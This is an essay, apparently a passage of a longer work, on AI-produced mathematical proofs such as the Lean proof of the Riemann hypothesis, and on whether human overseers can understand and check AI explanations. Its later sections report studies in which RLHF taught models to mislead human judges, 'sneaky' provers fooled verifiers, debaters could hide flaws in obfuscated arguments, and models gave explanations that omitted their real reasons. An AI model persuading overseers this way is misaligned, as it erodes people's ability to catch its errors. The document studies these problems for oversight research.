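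Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to Tao over the phone, which Tao called a refreshing change from communicating through AI. Tao could then summarise the strategy in a paragraph. The flow grows in rounds. Each round adds a small, rapidly varying correction, which the existing flow amplifies exponentially until the correction dominates and the next round can begin. The authors had spent weeks on E, the formula's term for the effort of making an explanation, and a phone call was then enough to convey the main ideas to a listener who already knew the field.

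The Riemann hypothesis provides both a middle case and the hardest one. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x had a chance of 1/ln x of being prime, we would expect about 37,607,950,000 primes below a trillion. There are 37,607,912,018, so the estimate is off by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error in estimating the number of primes below n never grows much faster than the square root of n, which is a million here. Mathematicians usually state it as the claim that all the zeros of a function called zeta, apart from some trivial ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2.

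In the autumn, an AI proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, that the real part of every nontrivial zero of the zeta function is within 3/8 of 1/2. Aaronson thinks this already had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had worked through the argument by 19 October, and contrasts it with other recent AI proofs that nobody had worked through.

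On the same day, Tao posted a sketch of a proof that Siegel zeros don't exist. These are hypothetical zeros, very close to 1, of functions related to the zeta function. The next day, in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026), he invited readers to use AI to explore such arguments through an older and better understood question. He presented this as using AI to improve people's understanding of mathematics rather than replace it.

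### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November, Alpöge released three results. Tao listed them that day in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in order of how well people had understood them.

The proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without outside force ranked highest. It came with a readable text and a Lean version. The same result for Navier–Stokes came next. Its text was technically readable too, but someone still had to write it up properly. Its broad strategy was clear because it followed a route experts had expected, in which a computer finds an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then turns it into an exact one.

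The last proof was of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to a wider family of functions. Alpöge produced it with Claude and released it only as Lean code, with a four-page announcement. The code has about 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files.

Checking the proof took about a day. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had coincidentally published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, as Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The questions are whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement rather than a slightly different one, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

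*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, includes a timed record of the early checks. All the files had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of release. By 19:06, a proof checker written independently in another programming language had checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes and accepted it.

The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had vetted the formal statement long before, as part of Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved that exact statement. Several proof checkers had accepted it, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound. Checking a proof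 of a major theorem usually takes months, as the mathematics writer Kit Yates notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

To trust the result, people needed to understand only its statement, which is a few lines long. None of the checks required following the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

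Aaronson was almost as confident that the proof would stand. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he observed that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. But he expected mathematicians to be satisfied only when they could explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, which he thought would probably take years because human mathematicians "move only at biological speeds".

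Alpöge had said the paper was missing because a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three days later he called the number a joke, and that the real length was 60,000 pages. He had aimed for length because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and he bet that most of it would prove unnecessary.

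Even 60,000 pages would take one reader 24 years at ten pages a day, 250 days a year. A hundred people could divide up the pages and finish in about twelve weeks, but none of them would know the whole argument.

Nobody knows how short the proof could be. Boolos's example showed that some theorems have no short proof in a given language, but there is no sign yet that this theorem is one of them. A 940-page attempt by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, tells us little about how long a complete proof has to be, because Masullo himself says it is far from ready, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the attempt on the day of Alpöge's release, a year earlier than planned. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, readers using AI models had reported problems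 in it.

### Mapping a proof nobody has read

Readers soon began to look for the argument inside the Lean code. The most detailed guide, an illustrated atlas titled *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), divides the proof into fourteen components and links them to particular lines of the code.

The atlas reduces the argument to one hard estimate and two transformations that mathematicians understand well. The estimate concerns certain sums over prime numbers, adjusted to measure how far the primes deviate from their expected pattern. It bounds a combination of these sums by roughly the square root of x for every x in a window from some number Y to Y to the power 3/2. If Y is 10,000, for instance, the window ends at a million. Such windows exist for arbitrarily large Y.

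If zeta had a zero with real part above 1/2, the sums would have to rise above the limit somewhere in those windows. The estimate rules this out, so there are no zeros to the right of 1/2. Zeta also has a symmetry that pairs each non-trivial zero on the left with one on the right, so there are no non-trivial zeros on the left either, and all of them lie on the line.

A reader with some training in the subject can follow this much, and the project behind the atlas had a computer check the last two parts separately, assuming the estimate. But the estimate is the difficult part. It uses chains of about √x constructions called theta lifts, together with Galois representations and other advanced tools from modern number theory. The atlas shows where these steps are in the code but does not explain why they work.

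Other readers surveyed the code statistically. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* draws every file as a rectangle and uses a program to guess each file's area of mathematics. The guesses agree with a language model's reading of the file only about half the time. The treemap also marks where each step of Alpöge's own outline seems to be in the code, using another reader's plan of the proof. Some steps are easy to locate, but for others the evidence is weak.

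So far nobody has found a new kind of mathematics in the Riemann proof. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that this surprised people, because Tao had said in March that the problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, compares the proof to the brute-force search with which the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. It is too early to be sure, because there could easily be a new idea in code that nobody has read. But if he is right, the year's least understood proof is hard because of its length and its prerequisites. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

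McBurnett writes that by 30 November, ten days after the release, no one had read all of the code. Press coverage had moved on to what the result meant for the profession. In *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, published on 4 December, Forshaw (2026) says the result has raised "difficult questions".

### From a checked proof to a textbook

Tao had seen this situation coming. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an August essay based on a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, he warned that a verified proof of a major result might soon exist that nobody understood well enough to explain. He argued that mathematicians had been careless about what they meant by solving a problem, and he divided the work into five stages:

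| Stage | What happens | Who can speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Someone finds a proof | AI already does |
| Verification | Someone establishes that it is correct | AI and proof checkers already do |
| Exposition | Someone writes it so that others can follow | AI has a mixed record, and Tao expects it to improve considerably |
| Digestion | Other mathematicians understand it, accept it and use it in their own work | Good writing helps, but authors and their tools can't do it alone |
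| Canonicalization | The result enters textbooks, with the right proof in place of the first one | Tao thinks AI can help least here |

These stages correspond fairly well to the kinds of work a new concept requires. Generation is D, exposition is E, and digestion is mostly T. Canonicalization shortens the lesson for later learners, as Euler and Cauchy did for calculus. Tao considers canonicalization the slowest and most valuable stage. AI has made the early stages much faster, so he expects unread proofs to pile up waiting for the later ones, which he calls proof indigestion.

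Tao may be too pessimistic about the last two stages. Acceptance by mathematicians requires mathematicians, more or less by definition, but the time it takes isn't fixed, and Tao himself used a chatbot to digest the Jacobian counterexample. An AI that could answer questions about each step of the Riemann proof might save readers a lot of time, though they would still need the same background knowledge to ask those questions.

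Tao also says that a proof can be too well written. When people write up a difficult argument, they usually leave signs of the difficulty, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph they have plainly rewritten several times. Readers can use these signs to see where to slow down. AI-written proofs often cover trivial steps at length and new ones only briefly, and polishing can make routine and difficult steps look equally simple. Tao calls the result "easy to read and hard to learn from". As a young man he covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

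His own post on the Jacobian conjecture is a good example of the alternative, because he says outright which step is a miracle and which kind of slice makes it happen. A smoother text could have given only the formulas that flatten the shape and a check that they work. Every line would be correct, but most readers would miss the most surprising part.

These traces help an overseer spend limited time on the steps most likely to contain a mistake or a new idea. In *This is normal bad work* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, the mathematician Sophie Huiberts argues that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. She adds that if someone else explained an important idea badly, the next author to use it should explain it better. She complains that OpenAI ignored these obligations in October, when it spread 372 results over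 719 documents.

### Whether a proof nobody understands is empty

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they define a proof as something that people can share and understand, and that gives them insight. Alpöge's code doesn't yet do this for anyone, so on their definition it isn't a proof. In September, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, they had asked more broadly, in *After Math* (2026), whether AI was about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. A month later, other researchers showed that the Lean version of OpenAI's solution doesn't match the written one.

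They concede that human proofs are often incomplete, with unstated assumptions and small mistakes, so the Lean code is more correct than most of what journals publish. It is worse only at conveying ideas, which is the criterion in their definition.

"Empty" still seems too strong, because people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. In 1976, Gary Miller devised a fast method for deciding whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. A later version of the method needs at most about 106,000 quick tests for a number with 100 digits. Its answers are now guaranteed without that assumption, and would be even if nobody ever read Alpöge's code. Many other theorems relied on the same assumption.

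But a guarantee of this kind covers only consequences that someone had already worked out. Sawin could improve the unit distance result because he knew how the construction worked. Mathematicians can't build on the Riemann proof in this way until somebody extracts its methods, which they had hoped for at least as much as the theorem.

Those who are less worried expect the understanding to come later. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to the work that would explain the new ideas. Tao thought the proof would take some time to understand, but noted that in this case there was at least a human author, Alpöge, to ask. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months, whereas most of the OpenAI results came from a single prompt. But he has said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, so there may be parts he can't explain.

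The optimists' case also assumes that people will still want to do the work. Tao (2026) questioned this on 3 September, shortly before the first fluid results came out. Whether fluid equations can blow up matters little for weather forecasting, since engineers and meteorologists already know what their simulations can do. The problem was valuable largely for what mathematicians would learn while solving it. Tao feared that a solution generated mainly by AI could contaminate the problem as a source of further advances. People put up with years of hard study partly because they hope to be first, and fewer may do so for a result that is already known.

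Two weeks of reading is not enough to tell which of these views is right. If mathematicians produce a readable proof in a few years, as Aaronson expects, it will probably have taken them far less effort than went into the problem in the 167 years between Riemann's paper and the solution. But they may never produce one if new results keep arriving faster than they can understand them.

### Why some results took longer

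The year's results, in order of release, look like this:

| Result | Released | Checked | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof | May | By experts, soon after | Companion paper; people soon extended it |
| Jacobian counterexample | By 21 July | By a short calculation | By 21 July, except for one step |
| Euler blowup with outside force | By 8 September | In Lean, by release | Key ideas by 8 September |
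| Weaker Riemann result | By 19 October | By experts, by 19 October | By 19 October |
| Euler blowup without force | 20 November | In Lean, by release | Readable proof at release |
| Navier–Stokes blowup without force | 20 November | In Lean, by release | Strategy clear at release; no finished paper |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | 20–21 November | Outline only, as of early December |
| Invariant subspace counterexample | 2 December | By researchers and proof checkers | Five-page paper at release |

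Length is the most obvious difference, since the arguments that people understood quickly are mostly a few pages long. A result is also easier to understand if it is a single object. Mathematicians can take apart even a puzzling counterexample and try variations, as Tao did with the multiplication of polynomials. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about infinitely many zeros, so it gives them no comparable object to examine.

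How quickly people understand a proof also depends on its prerequisites and on whether they have someone to ask. The Riemann proof is at a disadvantage in nearly every respect. It is enormously long, relies on half a century of number theory, and came without a paper, so we can't tell from this one case how much each factor contributes.

The three results of 20 November are easier to compare because they share an author, a date and much of the same technology. Much of the difference between them seems to come from E. People had already written a readable proof for Euler, part of one for Navier–Stokes, and none for Riemann. Some of the delay therefore reflects how much the authors had explained before publishing, and is weak evidence of how hard the ideas are to learn.

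The table also leaves out D. As Tao complains in his essay, companies rarely say how many attempts a result took, how much computing it used or how much people helped. Without those figures, nobody can compare the effort of understanding with the effort of discovery, even for the Jacobian map.

The cases also don't represent everything that AI systems tried, because companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures. Aaronson points out that the public heard about the unit distance problem but not about the hundreds of others that the model presumably failed to solve. The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, notes that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously capable AI, so nobody can say it was chosen because it happened to be easy for AI.

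A different kind of selection affects the measured speed of understanding. Mathematicians choose which results to explain, and they start with those that are short, famous or close to their own work. The Erdős problems database, a website that collects open questions, contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, a substantial number of which no expert has even confirmed to be correct. Some submitters said they weren't qualified to judge. Such proofs have no date of first explanation, so a table like the one above omits them and makes understanding look faster than it is.

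The First Proof project avoids part of the problem by fixing its questions beforehand. Mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never posted online. The second batch tested four AI systems that were publicly available in late May, and experts graded the answers for correctness and clarity. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. But the contributors already understood their problems, so the trial doesn't measure how long people take to learn an idea that only a machine has produced.

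## Explanations that persuade without giving understanding

A person who learns a new idea also needs a way to tell whether they have understood it. In school, someone else sets an exam to test this. But an overseer who learns a concept from the AI under review may have little to judge by except how convincing the explanation seems, and that impression is often wrong.

### Feeling that one understands

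In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the workings of 48 things such as zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and rated their understanding again, this time lower. Rozenblit and Keil named this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the effect, people overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes. Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and in expert adults.

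One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that everyday English encourages this confusion, since someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it. Similarly, a pupil who can use a rule to find the slope of x² may feel they know why the rule holds.

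Trying to explain something makes people more modest about what they know, including about things they didn't explain. In the first of three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated how well they understood six devices and then explained one. When they rated the devices again, their ratings had also fallen for the five they hadn't explained. People often give lower ratings the second time anyway, so the other two experiments added a group that copied out a text instead. Explaining still made people report knowing less. Asking overseers to explain a concept back may therefore make them usefully cautious, but you can't tell from their own ratings which part they have failed to grasp.

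Reading someone else's explanation can produce the same overconfidence. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who read explanations of an AI system's behaviour felt they understood it, but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. Irrelevant detail can also make a bad explanation more satisfying. In the online part of *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect*, readers with less expertise rated bad explanations higher when they contained superfluous neuroscience, while experts rated them lower. Expertise seems to offer some protection, but even an overseer with expertise in other areas is a novice at a concept they are still learning.

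### Accepting advice because it comes with reasons

Several experiments have tested whether explanations help people decide when to accept an AI's advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues asked people to classify reviews of beers or books as positive or negative, or to answer questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). An AI about as accurate as the participants recommended an answer and showed how confident it was. Some participants also saw reasons for the recommendation. No program could write good reasons for the law school questions, so one of the researchers prepared a short argument for every option, right or wrong, all in the same tone.

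With about 100 people in each group, the explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people were right 89 per cent of the time without them and 88 per cent with them. But for beer reviews and law school questions, reasons for the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes without help.

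Newer studies with language models have found much the same. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Plainly worded explanations led people to follow the AI more often but didn't make them more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased the use of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent but didn't significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice, which was 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them.

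Such results can look like a success because overall accuracy can rise even when people get no better at noticing mistakes. If the advice were right 80 per cent of the time, then on those last figures overall accuracy would rise from about 64 to 67 per cent. But an overseer is needed mainly for the 20 per cent of cases where the advice is wrong.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which also used law school questions, with an AI that got 60 per cent of them right. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5 per cent right, while those who also read its explanations got 72.5 per cent right, more than the AI itself. The people who read explanations corrected 47.5 per cent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5 per cent for the other group. Each group had just 20 people, but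 the difference in accuracy is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, where people have to work out the missing panel in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the answer, and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. The results probably differ because readers can compare each step of a verbal argument with a verbal question, but have more trouble matching a paragraph to a picture. If so, an explanation helps people catch errors when it contains something they already know how to check. An argument that relies on a concept they have only just met would contain less that they can check.

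Presenting both sides may help a little. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who thought they might solve a problem with more time were less likely to accept a wrong answer when the AI listed points for and against it than when it summarised its reasoning. In an earlier, similar test, Bansal and colleagues showed people the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, possibly because doubting an answer doesn't show what the right one is.

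### Training an AI to win approval

The wrong explanations in these studies mostly came from honest attempts. Developers might also unintentionally train an AI to be convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with a second model rating answers in their place. If raters can't tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one, the training rewards both equally.

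Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People judged the model's output on 250 sampled questions per task, before and after RLHF. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

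The training made the answers barely more correct, but people approved of them more often and made more mistakes in judging them:

| Task | Wrong judgments, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, scored by a model of ratings for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, scored by a model of general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
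| Programs, scored by two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, people ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They used the full three minutes both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they hadn't become careless.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found serious problems with the training. The scoring model never received the passage, and the model in training received so little of it that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were impossible to answer. It could therefore improve its score only by making its answers sound right. When they supplied the full passages and used a newer model, in the setup from the second row, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

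They didn't repeat the human judgments or rerun the other two setups, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They object that the experiment gives little evidence about how strong the effect is in ordinary training. That seems right. But the flaw also makes the experiment resemble the case of an overseer who lacks an AI's concepts and so would be rewarding arguments without access to what would settle them.

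*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top rating to more than 80 per cent and made empty rhetoric and unverified claims more common. It measured the language of the answers but did not test whether people believed them.

Developers can instead reward a model for being easy to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems. They had found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to judge. So they trained a smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They rewarded a "helpful" version of the larger model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" version for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. They then trained the verifier on solutions from both versions and repeated the process.

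As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. The helpful model gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained purely to be correct. The method also needs problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody could correct the verifier's mistakes. It makes solutions easy to check, which is different from the polish Tao complains about in AI-written proofs. But this is not the same as teaching, and the people in the experiment already knew school mathematics.

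### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

An overseer could also get help from a second AI. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debates in which two AIs defend opposite answers and a person judges between them. If one AI makes a false claim, the other can challenge it, and the debate narrows until it reaches a step the judge can check. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this with the same collection of passages that Wen and colleagues used. The judges couldn't read the passages, but the debaters could quote from them and a tool confirmed the quotations. People chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time with a debate and 60 per cent without one.

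That worked partly because the flaw in a wrong answer was usually in the passage, where the other debater could find it. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, which can arise when the flaw is harder to find. A debater can offer a long argument that contains a mistake, but neither side knows where it is.

Suppose one debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. The debater divides all the possible factors into a million ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. An honest opponent knows that the number isn't prime, because a quick test can establish this without finding any factors. At least one of the million assertions must be false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which could take longer than anyone can wait. If the opponent challenged an assertion at random, it would almost certainly be a true one. Here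 the opponent could show the judge the test, but other questions may have no such shortcut.

The judge has no good rule for these cases. The judge could accept every argument in which nobody can point to a mistake, but that would let the false one through, and rejecting every long argument that can't be checked in full would also throw out true ones. Christiano earlier defended oversight on the grounds that flaws are usually easy to confirm once someone points them out, but in these cases nobody can point to the flaw.

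Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) proposed different rules, called prover–estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, as before. The estimator only has to say how likely each one is to be true, rather than find the false one. The prover then picks one estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, the estimator could give each range a one-in-a-million chance of containing a factor. The prover doesn't know where the factors are either, so it can't show that any one estimate is wrong.

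They proved that an honest debater can win under these rules with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. The argument about the 600-digit number is not stable, because lowering every estimate by one in a million would reverse the verdict. So the guarantee is more likely to cover conclusions with several independent supports than those that depend on a long chain of steps, as the conclusions of many mathematical proofs do. The theorem is also about idealised debaters. Even a judge who always reached the right verdict might not learn the concept behind it.

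### When the explanation isn't what was checked

Formal proof does not always avoid these difficulties, even though a computer checks every step. AI companies often release a written proof for people along with a Lean version for computers, and readers may assume that the computer has checked the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed in October that this assumption can be false.

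In one example, ChatGPT was asked to turn a faulty proof into Lean. The proof was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and relied on the false claim that neither factor is negative. The factoring is also wrong, since at x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The Lean proof is valid, but the written explanation is still wrong.

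This happens because the AI keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem and has no access to the written argument. If that argument contains a mistake, the AI has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such departures in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. At one point, the written proof bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. In a step about the fluid's pressure, the two versions state different bounds and derive them by different methods. The written version cites a known theorem that the Lean version does not use.

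The researchers don't say that the written proof is wrong, and the Lean proof evidently works without the stronger estimate. The mismatch matters to someone who wants to learn from the text or reuse one of its steps, because the computer check guarantees the final theorem but not those steps. Comparing the versions by hand was slow, and the researchers warn that translating the Lean code back into English would only raise the question of whether the English matches the code. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs halt. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that ordinary papers are hard to translate.

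Torres notes that the Riemann proof can't have this problem yet because no one has written a readable version. The problem could arise as soon as someone does. That version might follow a different route from the 17 million lines, and readers would have to check it themselves.

An AI's explanation of its own decision can leave out what influenced it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always the first option. The models then leaned towards the first option on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. An overseer who wants to know why the AI acted as it did needs the actual reason. But they can learn a concept from any explanation that works, just as pupils learn calculus by a route that Newton never took.

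### Testing on cases the teacher didn't choose

An exam can reveal a failure that neither the teacher nor the learner has noticed, but only if somebody else picks the questions. Suppose a teacher says that n² + n + 41 is always prime and invites the pupil to try the numbers from 1 to 39. All 39 results are prime, so the pupil will probably be convinced. But 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, and the formula gives a non-prime for about four in ten of the numbers up to 1,000. An examiner who picked ten numbers from that range at random would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one non-prime.

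The same precaution, testing on new cases, works for people. Chromik's participants felt that they understood the AI, and only new cases showed that they didn't. In the chess lesson that Kim and colleagues imagine, the examiner would use such a test to check whether the student understood a machine's concept.

Detecting rare failures takes a long test. If an explanation misleads the learner in one case out of 20, a test with 20 random cases has a 36 per cent chance of missing every failure, and a test with 60 has about a 5 per cent chance. The test cases must also resemble those that matter, which is hard to arrange if the AI will work in situations nobody has met before.

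Marking the exam is even harder if the AI wrote the only answer key, because a high score then shows only that the learner agrees with the AI. The examiner also needs results that don't depend on what the AI says, such as whether a bridge stands or a new drug works.

Seeing such results changes how much people rely on an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the true answers came to follow unreliable advice less often. But the advice's influence fell to about chance level only among people who were already very confident in their own answers and saw that the AI was consistently unhelpful. Someone who has just learned a concept from the AI is unlikely to start with that confidence.
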